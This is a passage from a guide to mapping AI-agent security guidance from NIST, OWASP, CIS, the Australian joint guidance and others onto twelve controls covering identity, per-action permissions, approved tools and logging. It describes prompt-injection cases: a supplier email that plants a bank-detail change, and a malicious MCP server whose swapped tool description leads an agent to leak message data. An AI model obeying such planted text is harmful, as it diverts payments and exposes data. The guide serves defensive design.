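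CIS's practice answers the first part of the objection. Its three separate guides all interpret the same numbered Controls, so separate explanations can share a set of rows. Each cell in the matrix likewise points to a passage, and a reader who wants to understand the attack can go back to OWASP. Box-ticking is more of a risk with five separate checklists, because they contain more boxes and people who meet the same question five times tend to paste in the same answer. Careful wording helps more than merging the checklists, because a manager can't honestly tick a row that requires a successful trial unless the trial has succeeded.

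The objection is right that a matrix doesn't model how failures interact, so a company that has one still needs to trace likely attacks through its system from start to finish.

### Turning a recommendation into a control

A control should have one actor, one action, one object and a condition that someone can check. Many recommendations lack most of these. According to the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, agents "should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions". Nobody can watch a model consider something, and the model is the very part that the attacker is trying to steer. A version that someone can check would be:

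> The mailbox tool labels every supplier email as outside text before the model receives it.

The actor is the mailbox tool, the action is labelling, the object is the email, and the condition is that the label is added before the model reads the text. A colleague can check this by looking at the input the model received.

The actor in a control should normally be a person or ordinary software, not the model. The verb should describe something visible, such as "refuses", "records" or "deletes". A writer who uses "ensure", "manage" or "consider" usually hasn't yet decided what should happen. Some recommendations can't become controls on an agent. For example, the agencies' sensible advice to "upskill the organisation to build AI literacy" belongs in the training plan.

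Here are four passages on agent permissions:

- NIST's AC-6 limits users, and processes acting for them, to the access that their assigned tasks require.
- The joint guidance recommends: "Limit privileges of AI agents to the minimum required for its task".
- The Center for Internet Security's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* lists "capability scoping and privilege boundaries" among the requirements in its agents guide.
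- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the submission that also reproduces AIUC-1, proposes eight control outcomes for agents. One is that every agent has "a unique, attributable identity" and no more access than its approved task requires.

To decide whether to merge two passages, the team can ask whether the same test would show that the system meets both. Suppose a tester uses the agent's account to try to change a supplier's bank details, and the database rejects the change. That result is evidence that the system meets AC-6, the joint guidance and the CIS phrase, so the three passages can share a row, although the CIS phrase is broad enough to cover other things too.

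The team can split a passage if an agent could meet one half of it and fail the other. AIUC's passage can be split this way. The purchasing agent might have its own account with permission to edit everything, which would meet the identity half but fail the access half. Or it might share a tightly restricted account with three people in the accounts department, which would meet the access half but fail the identity half. The identity half therefore goes in one row, and the access half joins the three merged passages in another.

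The merged row still doesn't specify when the check happens. In the support-ticket scenario, the organisation granted access at start-up and the agent then relied on old decisions. CIS also lists access controls "for every tool call", and the joint guidance recommends verifying authorisation for each request. The row can include that:

> The system that receives an agent's request refuses it unless the action is on the list approved for the agent's current task.

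This is stricter than AC-6, which doesn't mention timing, so the AC-6 cell must show that NIST's text supports only part of the row.

### How wide a row should be

Publishers divide the same subject into different numbers of controls. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* matches AC-2, the SP 800-53 control on managing accounts, with eleven controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's set. If a matrix used AC-2 as a row, all eleven would share one cell, and a company with ten of them could look the same as a company with all eleven. Giving each of the eleven its own row would repeat AC-2 eleven times, and one NIST control would look like eleven points of agreement.

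"The organisation controls what its agents can access" is too broad. Every source supports it, so its row shows no difference between them. The company could mark this control as met by producing an access policy while the purchasing agent could still edit bank details. West and colleagues compared frameworks under four headings from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: govern, map, measure and manage. Those headings are reasonable for comparing policy documents, but they wouldn't help anyone find a missing payment limit.

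"The payment system holds any transfer above €5,000 to a payee added in the last 30 days" is too narrow for a common control. It may be an excellent setting for this company, but none of the six sources contains it. The row would therefore be blank for every source, and readers could wrongly conclude that none of them recommends human approval. It would also go out of date whenever the finance director changed the limit. The row should cover approval of high-impact actions in general, with the figures in a settings field beside it. NIST uses the blanks in its catalogue this way.

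If only one source supports a row, the team should check whether the row is worded too narrowly. Sometimes the wording is fine, and the row is the unusual safeguard that justified adding that source.

### The twelve controls

The rest of the matrix uses the twelve controls below. Where a control mentions a "set" time or limit, the company chooses the value.

| No. | Control | Wording |
|---|---|---|
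| 1 | Agent inventory and owner | The security team registers each agent, with a named owner, before the agent gets access to any company system. |
| 2 | Distinct identity and short-lived credentials | (a) The identity system gives each agent an account that no person or other agent shares. (b) It ends the agent's credentials after a set time. |
| 3 | Least privilege checked at each action | The system that receives an agent's request refuses it unless the action is on the list approved for the agent's current task. |
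| 4 | Approved tools | The agent's software blocks any call to a tool, or a version of a tool, that the owner has not approved. |
| 5 | Vetted suppliers and components | The owner checks the origin and known flaws of each outside model, MCP server and software package before the agent uses it. |
| 6 | Authenticated communication between agents | The software around each agent rejects a message from another agent unless it can verify the sender and the content. |
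| 7 | Untrusted input | (a) The agent's software screens outside text for planted instructions before the model reads it. (b) It labels the text it lets through as untrusted. |
| 8 | Memory and context | (a) The memory store rejects any entry without an approved, recorded origin. (b) The agent's software clears the context between tasks. |
| 9 | Human approval | The system that carries out a high-impact action holds it until an authorised person approves that action. |
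| 10 | Isolation and resource limits | (a) The network blocks the agent from systems its task does not require. (b) The platform stops any task that passes a set limit on time, tool calls or cost. |
| 11 | Traceable logs | Each connected system records the agent's identity, request and result in a log that the agent cannot change. |
| 12 | Monitoring, stopping and recovery | (a) The monitoring system alerts a named person when the agent's activity passes set limits. (b) That person can stop the agent within a set time. (c) The owner can restore the records it changed. |

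Applying the splitting test strictly would turn these twelve rows into eighteen, one for each requirement. The table combines some requirements because the same people usually handle them. For example, the team that creates an agent's account normally sets the lifetime of its credentials too. A row with lettered parts passes only if every part does, and the team should record the result for each part. A company where different departments handle these parts may prefer eighteen rows.

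Another team with the same sources could reasonably arrive at ten or fifteen controls instead of twelve. AIUC's submission lists eight outcomes, but one of them combines approved tools, validation, limits and logging. None covers an agent register or supplier vetting, which the submission handles elsewhere.

The list covers the security of an agent in use. It leaves out how a developer trains the model, which is a question for the model's supplier. It also leaves out checking for duplicate invoices, which belongs to the baseline because an accounts department needs that check with or without an agent. The list has no row for the effect of a wrongly withheld payment on a small supplier, so a company that maps the part of ISO/IEC 42001 that covers such effects would have to add one.

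The supplier's email shows how the rows depend on each other. Screening under control 7 might catch the note about the new bank account. If it doesn't, control 3 should still make the database refuse the change. If the company has mistakenly put bank details on the approved list, the payment still goes to a person for approval under control 9. But if that person sees only the agent's summary, which repeats the attacker's claim that the accounts team confirmed the change, the failure of control 7 also weakens control 9. The approver therefore needs to see the original email and the old bank details, a requirement that becomes clear only when the rows are read together.

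### Why testing has no row

Several sources make testing a separate requirement. One of AIUC's eight outcomes consists entirely of tests, run before launch and at intervals afterwards. One objective in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* is for customers to conduct or commission independent audits of their own use of AI.

The matrix nevertheless treats testing as operating evidence, because a company could run every test on schedule, fail them all and still satisfy a row that required testing. The result that matters, whether the database refused the change of bank details, belongs with control 3. AIUC's example of the unauthorised refund also separates the control from the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend using evaluation results to validate existing controls.

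The team still has to record each passage on testing from the sources, with any stated frequency, in an evidence field beside the controls it applies to. AIUC-1's requirement for regular outside tests of tool calls would go beside controls 3 and 4 if the company added that source. A general recommendation to simulate attacks goes beside all twelve controls. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its provider's audits, so a report from the model's supplier can't be the only evidence.

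The drawback of this arrangement is that anyone who wants an overview of the company's testing has to collect it from twelve places. A company whose regulator examines the testing programme itself may want a thirteenth row for it. Testers will sometimes find a weakness that fits none of the twelve controls, and the team should then consider whether the list is missing a control.

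## Recording how each source relates to a control

Once the rows and columns are settled, the team can fill in the cells. Ticks don't record how a source relates to a control, although they are the quickest to enter. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's method for recording that relationship.

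For example, a mapping might link one standard's Identity Governance control to AC-2, the SP 800-53 control on managing accounts. The two could be equivalent or only overlap, or Identity Governance could be one part of AC-2 or something a company has to do beforehand. A company that already has identity governance has met AC-2 if the two are equivalent, but if they only overlap it has work left, and a tick in the mapping doesn't show how much.

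Scarfone and colleagues later supply the missing detail with an example from a NIST project on zero trust architecture, a design in which systems don't trust a request just because it comes from inside the network. Identity Governance is a software function that manages accounts and access centrally. It supports AC-2 and is integral to it, because it authorises users and assigns their privileges. It also supports AC-4, which controls where information can flow. There it is a prerequisite, because the flow rules depend on identities that already exist, and a tick beside each control would not show this difference.

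The method has three steps: state what the mapping is for, choose a style of relationship, then evaluate each pair and document the result.

### Stating the use case

The use case records five assumptions: who will use the mapping, why they need it, which types of concept it links, which direction it runs in and how exhaustive it is. For the purchasing company, two sentences are enough:

The security team and the purchasing manager need to know which passages in the six sources recommend each of the twelve controls, and what each passage leaves out. The mapping goes from source passage to common control and includes only direct relationships.

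The types of concept matter because one document can contain several, such as risks, recommendations and roles. The team also has to choose a level of detail. SP 800-53 groups its controls into 20 families, and mapping to whole families would be quick but not very useful. Mapping every enhancement could take far longer than the result is worth. The purchasing company maps to single controls and uses an enhancement only when the control is too general.

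Recording only direct relationships keeps the mapping readable. AC-6, the least-privilege control, is somewhat relevant to nearly all twelve rows, since an agent with less access can do less damage of any kind. If the matrix recorded every such link, AC-6 would appear almost everywhere, and readers couldn't tell where it matters most. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording the strongest direct relationships for this reason.

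### Four styles of relationship

A **concept crosswalk**, such as a matrix of ticks, records only that two concepts are related. It is useful for pointing readers to more information, and for a first draft in which a group agrees on the pairs before describing how they relate.

A **supportive relationship mapping** records how one concept can help to achieve another.

A **set theory relationship mapping** treats two concepts as sets and records how much they overlap. Each entry also needs a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the words), semantic (comparing the meanings) or functional (comparing the results of carrying out each concept).

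A **structural relationship mapping** records a parent-child hierarchy, usually within one document. For example, AC-6 is a child of the Access Control family. This style is fully objective, but it doesn't show whether the child is necessary for achieving the parent.

The crosswalk has no values to choose from and the structural style has only "parent-child". The other two styles allow these values:

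| Style | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Supports | A, alone or with other concepts, can achieve B in whole or in part |
| Supportive | Is supported by | B, alone or with other concepts, can achieve A in whole or in part |
| Supportive | Identical | A and B have exactly the same wording |
| Supportive | Equivalent | A and B have the same meaning in different words |
| Supportive | Contrary | Some element of A contradicts some element of B |
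| Supportive | No relationship | A and B are unrelated, or too weakly related for another value |
| Set theory | Subset of | B contains everything in A and more |
| Set theory | Intersects with | A and B overlap, and each has content that the other lacks |
| Set theory | Equal | A and B are the same, though not necessarily word for word |
| Set theory | Superset of | A contains everything in B and more |
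| Set theory | No relationship | A and B don't overlap |

A mapper can add one of three properties to a "supports" or "is supported by" relationship. "Example of" means that the supporting concept is one way, but not the only way, to achieve the supported concept. "Integral to" means that the supporting concept is a necessary component of the supported concept. "Precedes" means that it is a prerequisite but not a component, just as registering the purchasing agent comes before giving it an account.

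The set-theory value can depend on the rationale. Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST requirements on managing identities that have nearly identical wording, but one covers "users" and the other "individuals". The requirements intersect on a syntactic rationale, because each contains a word the other lacks, but they are equal on a semantic rationale if the two words mean the same thing in their respective documents.

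Set theory mapping works best when the items in most pairs are equal or one contains the other, as with two editions of the same standard. The purchasing company's sources differ so much that most pairs would be labelled "intersects with", which is only slightly more informative than a tick. The company therefore uses the supportive style.

That style has a weakness too, because "supports" covers achieving a control in whole or in part, and the purchasing manager needs to know which. The company adds a match level to each record, based on the test for the row:

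- Close: a company that did what the passage recommends would be expected to pass the test.
- Partial: a company could do what the passage recommends and still fail.
- Risk only: the passage describes the danger but recommends no safeguard.

NIST allows custom styles but warns that extra types make mappings harder to link. Recording the match level in addition to NIST's values avoids most of that problem.

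### Converting set-theory mappings

A team may want to reuse a mapping that someone else made in the set-theory style. Scarfone and colleagues give a conversion:

| Set-theory value | Supportive value |
|---|---|
| Subset of | Supports (integral to) |
| Equal | Equivalent |
| Superset of | Is supported by (integral to) |
| Intersects with | No automatic conversion |

"Intersects with" has no counterpart because it records an overlap without describing it. An expert has to read the pair again unless the team keeps it as a crosswalk entry.

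The other conversions need some care. NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer*, a guide to a file format for mappings, compares "Implement TLS" with "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above". TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The guide classes the general requirement as a subset of the strict one when comparing their wording, because the strict one adds a minimum version. It classes the general requirement as a superset when comparing their function, because four versions of TLS satisfy it and only two satisfy the strict one. Both answers are correct, but someone who reads "superset" as "stronger" could conclude that a system running TLS 1.0 meets the strict requirement.

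The conversion table also gives the wrong property for the functional answer. It turns "superset of" into "is supported by (integral to)", which would mean nobody can implement TLS without version 1.2 or later. Version 1.0 is still TLS, so the right property is "example of". The conversion works when the sets contain requirements, but can fail when they contain ways of meeting a requirement. Scarfone and colleagues advise checking a mapping's context before converting it, and the rationale is the first thing to check.

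### The fields of a cell

Each record in the purchasing company's matrix has seven fields:

- Source version: the document and edition, as in the register.
- Passage: a reference precise enough for a colleague to find the words, with a short quotation if the licence allows it.
- Relationship: NIST's value and property, plus the match level.
- Direction: normally from the passage to the control. "Supports" becomes "is supported by" when read the other way.
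- Reason: a sentence or two on why the reviewer chose that relationship and what the passage leaves out.
- Reviewer: who made the record, who checked it and when.
- Confidence: high, medium or low.

Confidence means how sure the reviewer is that the record is correct, as NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index* defines it. People easily confuse this with the strength of a match. NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024), a guide for people who submit mappings to NIST, has an optional strength score from 0 to 10 for the similarity of two passages. Equal passages get 10, and passages about as similar as they are different get 4 to 6. NIST gives no method for choosing a score, and two reviewers would have trouble agreeing whether a pair is a 7 or an 8. The match level, by contrast, has only three values and a test for choosing among them.

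The three records below are for control 3, least privilege checked at each action. This control requires the receiving system to refuse any action that isn't on the approved list for the agent's current task. One record is for AC-6, which is the partial match, and the other two are for the joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate.

| Field | Close match | Partial match | Risk only |
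|---|---|---|---|
| Source version | Careful Adoption, May 1, 2026 | SP 800-53, release 5.2.0 | Careful Adoption, May 1, 2026 |
| Passage | Deploying, Governance, opening sentence: "centralised policy decision points for each action" | AC-6: only the access that assigned tasks require | Design and configuration risks: permissions checked "only once at system startup" |
| Relationship | Supports (example of); close | Supports (integral to); partial | No supportive relationship; risk only |
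| Direction | Passage to control | Passage to control | Control to passage: the control would reduce the risk |
| Reason | A central service that decides on each action is one way to do the check. The sentence doesn't mention the current task. | The approved list has to follow least privilege, but AC-6 doesn't specify when to check it. | An attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. The paragraph recommends no remedy. |
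| Reviewer | JP, checked by LM | JP, checked by LM | JP, checked by LM |
| Confidence | Medium | High | High |

The properties don't measure how closely a source matches the control. AC-6 is "integral to" the control but only a partial match. Suppose the purchasing agent gets permission to edit supplier records while it enters a new supplier, and keeps that permission when it goes back to paying invoices. The company may have followed AC-6 when it first set the permissions, but the database would still accept the attacker's change of bank details. A central decision service is a close match but only an "example of" the control, because the supplier database could do the check itself.

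Someone who copied only the guidance's bullet points into the matrix would have missed the close match, which is in the introduction to the part on governance. The bullets below it cover policies, legal accountability and training, but not a check at each action. The match is close partly because a bullet elsewhere in the guidance recommends limiting permissions "to the minimum scope required for approved tasks", which supplies the missing connection to the task. That bullet gets its own record in the same cell, as a partial match.

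In the finished matrix, the close match and the risk-only record also share a cell because they come from the same document. If the agencies had described the danger without recommending a safeguard, the cell would contain only the risk-only record. A tick would look the same in both cases, so the company could cite government support for a safeguard that no government had recommended.

When a reviewer reads a source and finds nothing for a row, the cell should contain "read, nothing found" and the date. NIST advises against drawing any conclusion from what a published mapping leaves out, because readers can't tell how complete it is. In the company's own matrix, a blank cell will mean that nobody has checked the source for that row, provided reviewers always fill in the cell after reading.

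### Why mappings don't form chains

If a supplier has mapped its standard to SP 800-53, and the company has mapped SP 800-53 to its own rows, it is tempting to join the two mappings and skip reading the supplier's standard. A small example shows why this fails. Take three controls, each a set of two requirements:

- A = {the agent has its own account, the agent cannot edit bank details}
- B = {the agent cannot edit bank details, a person approves large payments}
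- C = {a person approves large payments, the log records every payment}

A and B overlap because both ban editing bank details. B and C overlap because both require approval by a person. But A and C have no requirement in common. So knowing that A intersects with B and B intersects with C doesn't establish any relationship between A and C. A company that claimed partial credit for C because it had met all of A would have met none of C's requirements.

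The same mistake is easy to make inside a matrix, where two sources that support the same row can seem to agree with each other when they don't. Control 2 requires that each agent has its own account and that its credentials expire. If one source recommends only separate accounts and another only expiry, both are subsets of the row, but the two recommendations don't overlap.

If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, provided both mappings use the same rationale and the same edition of B. Supportive relationships are less predictable, and Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

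NIST nevertheless offers a tool that builds chains, which Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024) describe in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*. A user might want to know how requirement 3.4.1 of SP 800-171, a NIST standard for contractors that handle sensitive government information, relates to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The requirement maps to CM-8 in SP 800-53, and CM-8 maps to four entries in the framework. According to Keller and colleagues, these results are neither verified nor authoritative, and are only "potentially related" even when the recorded relationships are "equal". The purchasing company can use such a chain to find passages to read, but shouldn't copy its results into a cell.

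### Checking the mapping with a second reviewer

Choosing a match level takes judgement, so two careful people will sometimes choose differently. Scarfone and colleagues recommend mapping a representative sample first and asking other experts to review it together with the use case. The review can expose a badly chosen style before anyone fills in the whole matrix, and it limits the effect of one person's bias.

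The purchasing company could do it this way:

1. Two people take the same 50 pairs, each consisting of a passage and a control. The sample includes some pairs that probably don't match.
2. Each person records a match level and a reason without seeing the other's answers.
3. They compare answers and calculate how well they agree.
4. They settle each difference by going back to the text, and rewrite any definition that caused several differences.
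5. One of them maps the rest, and the other checks it.

A simple percentage overstates agreement, because two people who guessed would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the invented results below, "no support" combines "risk only" and "nothing found":

| | Reviewer 2: close | Reviewer 2: partial | Reviewer 2: no support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: close | 12 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
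| Reviewer 1: partial | 3 | 14 | 3 | 20 |
| Reviewer 1: no support | 0 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50 |

The reviewers agree on 12 + 14 + 12 = 38 of the 50 pairs, so the observed agreement is 38/50 = 0.76.

The next step is to calculate how often the two reviewers would agree by chance if each kept the same totals. Reviewer 1 chose "close" for 16 of the 50 pairs and Reviewer 2 for 15, so the probability that both would choose it by chance is (16/50) × (15/50) = 0.096. For "partial" it is (20/50) × (20/50) = 0.160, and for "no support" it is (14/50) × (15/50) = 0.084. These add up to an expected chance agreement of 0.34.

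Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.76 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.42 / 0.66 ≈ 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.6 as substantial agreement. The differences listed in the table are more useful to the team. All twelve involve "partial", and neither reviewer called a pair close when the other found no support, so the definition of "partial" needs revising.

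Two reviewers could easily differ on the passage about checking permissions only at startup. It describes a risk, but the scenario below it describes functions that "should require per-request verification". One reviewer might read that as a recommendation and record a partial match, while the other treats it as part of a story. The team could add a rule to the use case that wording inside a scenario counts only if the document's recommendations repeat it.

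Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose two reviewers sort 50 pairs into "support" and "no support". They agree on "no support" for 46 pairs, and each finds support in two pairs where the other finds none. They agree 92% of the time, but kappa is about −0.04 because they never agree on "support". The sample should therefore contain a fair number of pairs at each level. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, since two people from the same department may misread a passage in the same way. For the row on human approval, a good second reviewer would be someone from another department who approves payments.

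### Publishing a mapping through OLIR or OSCAL

The purchasing company can keep its matrix in an unpublished spreadsheet. Publishing a matrix is more useful to an organisation that issues a standard, or to a supplier whose customers keep asking how its controls relate to NIST's.

NIST runs a public catalogue of mappings called the National Online Informative References Program (OLIR). Each mapping compares a NIST publication with one other document, which may also come from NIST. The company could submit a mapping between its twelve controls and SP 800-53, but not one between OWASP's list and ISO/IEC 27001. The catalogue accepts crosswalks, supportive mappings and set-theory mappings.

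The submitter fills in a template and posts the mapping on a public website. NIST then screens it and opens it to public comment for 30 days. The submitter has another 30 days to respond before the mapping can become final. The template doesn't allow colons in identifiers, so OWASP's "LLM06:2025" would have to be changed. NIST requires an explanation of a supportive relationship in its table of fields but describes it as optional in the accompanying text. A submitter should always write one, because readers will need it.

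If NIST doesn't own the other document in a catalogued mapping, it hasn't validated the submitter's judgements, according to Keller and colleagues. They generally prefer mappings that NIST made or validated, or that the document's owner made, and they favour mappings that describe the relationship over plain crosswalks. They add that a mapping doesn't show that an organisation complies with either document. According to a February 2026 announcement from P-SSCRM (2026), a framework for managing software supply chain risks, OLIR had accepted the framework's mapping to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. That mapping is a crosswalk, so a reader still has to work out how each pair relates.

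OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is NIST's family of file formats for security controls. Version 1.2.0, whose release files on SourceForge (2025) are dated December 12, 2025, added a format for mappings. This format has the five set-theory values but splits equality into "equal-to", for requirements that differ at most in things like spelling and grammar, and "equivalent-to", for requirements with the same meaning in different words. A file can also define its own relationship values, so the company could keep "supports".

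NIST's outline of the OSCAL mapping format requires each file to include its method, rationale, status and purpose, and each entry to include its source, target and relationship. The method field can show that a person made the mapping, which will matter if the company later lets AI draft some records. The fields for confidence and the people responsible are optional in OSCAL, but the company's matrix requires both.

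Software can read an OSCAL file and list the mappings that a changed control might affect. But to use OSCAL, the team would first have to turn each source into a machine-readable catalogue, including the unnumbered recommendations in the joint guidance. That work could be worthwhile for a supplier that maintains hundreds of mapped controls for many customers. The purchasing company's table has twelve rows and six columns, so a spreadsheet with the seven fields is enough.

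## Shared controls on identity, permissions, tools and suppliers

Controls 1 to 6 cover which agents a company has, what those agents can do and what outside software they depend on. Most of the safeguards are already common in ordinary IT, but they must be applied more often to agents. An agent can start a new task, load a new tool or create a sub-agent within minutes, so a check made at installation or log-in soon goes out of date.

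Three of the six columns rest on second-hand or partial text, so a reviewer should be less confident in their cells:

- The OWASP cells use remedies from the agent list that a software developer, Will Velida, quotes in *Preventing Identity and Privilege Abuse in AI Agents* and *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*. Both articles are about Biotrackr, an agent he built to answer questions about health data.
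- The CIS cells combine safeguards from version 8.1 of the CIS Controls with CIS's own summaries of its agents and MCP guides. A team should replace them with the guides' wording for each safeguard.
- ISO/IEC 27001 is a paid standard, so the ISO cells use only published control titles. A title gives a control's subject but not its requirements, so no ISO match here is better than partial.

### Control 1: agent inventory and owner

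Suppose an employee in accounts connects a trial agent to the shared mailbox and later leaves the company. The agent keeps its access, and nobody updates or monitors it.

A register prevents this only if someone compares it with the agents that are running. The security team can list the running agents from sign-in records, the logs of systems that agents call, and network scans. The team should block any agent on this list that is missing from the register until somebody explains it. An agent in the register that no longer runs may still have working keys, which the team should cancel.

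Sub-agents complicate this because nobody can register each one by hand. According to Velida, an administrator in Microsoft's identity system for agents sets up a "blueprint" with named owners, and the system creates many agent identities from it. A company can then register the blueprint, and each sub-agent still gets its own identity.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go furthest, recommending that organisations keep a trusted registry, regularly compare it with the live agents, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Another bullet covers ownership of risk, so the match is close. NSA recommends an inventory of MCP agents and tools with their versions and patch history, plus regular scans for unauthorised servers. It suggests comparing each scan with the last because servers can change ports. It doesn't recommend refusing access to unregistered agents,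 so the match is partial.

CIS safeguard 5.5 requires an inventory of service accounts that lists each account's owner, purpose and review date and is checked at least quarterly. This inventory would miss an agent that uses an employee's login. In SP 800-53, CM-8 covers the inventory of system components and AC-2 covers approval of new accounts. OWASP's remedy covers the components inside an agent more than the agent itself. The ISO control with the closest title is A.5.9, "Inventory of information and other associated assets".

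Microsoft's existing crosswalk shows how a mapping for this row can overstate coverage. Microsoft rates CIS safeguard 1.1 as fully covered by a module that scans for unregistered agents. But 1.1 is about devices such as laptops and servers, so a company could find every agent and still have no list of its laptops.

### Control 2: distinct identity and short-lived credentials

If the purchasing agent uses the accounts department's shared login, no one can tell from the log whether a person or the agent changed a record. The agent also gets every permission attached to that login. Biotrackr's host application can access a store of secret keys and several logging services, so Velida gave the Biotrackr agent a separate identity to keep an attacker who took over the agent from gaining that access too.

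A separate cryptographic identity works roughly like this:

1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in the software, outside the text that the model reads.
2. The identity system finds the agent in the register and signs a certificate that links the public key to the agent's name.
3. When a task starts, the software proves that it holds the private key and receives a token. The token is a signed record of the agent's name, the system it may contact and the expiry time.
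4. The supplier database checks the signature, the name and the expiry time before it acts.

Anyone who copies an ordinary "bearer" token can use it until it expires. NSA points out that MCP servers rely on bearer tokens, and that the protocol leaves their renewal, cancellation and reuse to whoever builds the system. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* describes tokens tied to a key held by the agent's software, so a thief needs the key as well.

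"Short-lived" can mean very different things. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* describes a design with a default token life of five minutes, with renewal for longer tasks. On Biotrackr's platform, the underlying tokens typically change every 24 hours. CIS safeguard 5.3 disables accounts after 45 days without use. A company could describe any of these as "a set time", so the matrix needs the actual figure in its settings field. Short token lives limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, but even a five-minute limit wouldn't prevent the damage from the supplier's email, which happens within seconds through a valid session.

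When an agent acts for a particular person, AWS recommends passing that person's identity as signed information in the token, without giving the agent the person's own credentials. The payment log could then show that the purchasing agent acted at a named manager's request.

OWASP recommends both halves of the control in its remedies for ASI03, "Identity & Privilege Abuse". The joint guidance also recommends both, though it covers credentials that expire when the job ends in its appendix of measures to have in place before adopting agents. It goes further than the row by recommending a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, and proof that the agent is running unmodified code.

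The NSA cell needs separate entries for parts (a) and (b). Part (a) is "risk only" because NSA describes MCP's failure to link sessions to identities but doesn't recommend a separate account for each agent. For part (b), NSA recommends time-bound signatures and expiry times on messages. These limit the reuse of a captured message but don't end the agent's credentials, so a second reviewer might reasonably rate part (b) "risk only" as well.

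In SP 800-53, IA-9 covers half of the row by requiring unique identification of services, and IA-5 covers the other half by requiring new credentials after a period the organisation sets. CIS safeguard 5.5 helps to find agent accounts, and the Center for Internet Security says its guides strongly emphasise managing credentials throughout their life. By title, the nearest ISO controls are A.5.16, "Identity management", and A.5.17, "Authentication information". Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* instead places agent identities under A.8.2, "Privileged access rights". That title fits control 3 better, since an agent with few rights still needs its own identity.

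### Control 3: least privilege checked at each action

This control prevents an agent from using a permission that was right for an earlier task. The technical problem is that the receiving system must identify the current task without trusting the model to report it.

For the purchasing agent, ordinary software can open a task when an invoice arrives and attach a permission list:

- read order 8812
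- read the record of supplier 305
- request one payment, up to the invoice amount, to the account already on file.

Every tool call passes through a gateway, which sends the agent's name, the task, the action and the record concerned to a decision service. The service blocks any action that isn't on the task's list of permitted actions, and the list expires when the task closes. When the attacker's note leads the model to request a change of bank details, the service blocks the request. The model can't add the permission because the service never accepts the list from the model. Cloudflare likewise says that the prompt can express what the company wants, but enforcement belongs where the calls happen.

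Agents need more than a login check at every call. Biotrackr's gateway checks a key or token on each request, but Velida acknowledges that the gateway doesn't check whether the request fits the user's question. The agent can also perform any operation its database role permits. A purchasing agent built this way would pass the login check and then change the bank details.

Writing the lists takes the most work. Invoices are alike, so one template will cover most of them. For an agent that does open-ended research, the company would have to choose between a long list and frequent refusals.

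OWASP recommends rechecking each privileged step with a central policy engine, and tying permissions to a subject, resource, purpose and duration. It goes beyond the row by recommending tokens tied to a signed statement of intent. A system rejects the token if the request doesn't match the statement. The joint guidance is also close to the row. Its clearest passage, a bullet on privileges and authentication, recommends verifying identity and authorisation "for each request". The team should cite this bullet ahead of the sentence on governance.

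The NSA recommends giving MCP processes least privilege and explicitly denying them access they don't need, but it doesn't mention tasks. It also notes that MCP has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts, so the company has to build a check for these permissions outside the protocol. The access controls that the Center for Internet Security lists for every tool call aren't tied to a task either. ISO covers access in A.5.15, "Access control", A.5.18, "Access rights", and A.8.3, "Information access restriction".

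In SP 800-53, AC-24 and AC-6 together cover the row. AC-24, "Access Control Decisions", requires an organisation to apply its access decisions to each request before it enforces them, and AC-6 ties access to assigned tasks. However, neither AC-24 nor IA-9 is in NIST's low, moderate or high baseline, so a company that adopts only the moderate baseline will have AC-6 without the check at each request.

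### Control 4: approved tools

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and an input format. The description goes into the model's context, so whoever writes it can influence the agent before the agent calls any tool.

NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation, then switched to a harmful one after its second use. The new description led the agent to expose message data from the trusted server.

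An allow-list of tool names wouldn't have caught the switch. It can also fail when two tools share a name, because many MCP clients can't specify which one to call. A safer entry contains the server's address, the tool's name and version, and a hash of the tool's description and input format. The agent's software recalculates the hash at each connection and, if the hash has changed, blocks the tool until the owner approves the new version.

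The hash does not detect a change if the supplier that runs the server alters the code behind a tool but leaves the description alone. The company can avoid this by running its own copy of the server and keeping it at a fixed version. NSA also prefers local servers for private data, to reduce leaks.

The owner should approve individual functions as well as servers, so that the purchasing agent can read a supplier's record but not edit it.

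The joint guidance recommends an approved list of "tools and versions", regularly verified as secure. It also recommends avoiding persuasive language in tool descriptions, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. OWASP recommends pinning tools, prompts and settings by content hash, with automatic rollback if a hash changes. The CIS summary includes strict tool allowlisting, and Astrix's *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, written by a co-author of the guides, says the MCP guide covers tools that change after integration. Together with CIS safeguard 2.5 on authorised software, these CIS controls closely match the recommendations from OWASP and the joint guidance.

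NSA partly covers the control on tools by advising caution with automatic tool discovery unless the company can verify a tool's origin or authorisation. SP 800-53's CM-7(5) permits only listed software to run on a system, but this is also partial coverage because an MCP tool may run on someone else's system. ISO's closest title, A.8.19, "Installation of software on operational systems", has the same limitation.

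### Control 5: vetted suppliers and components

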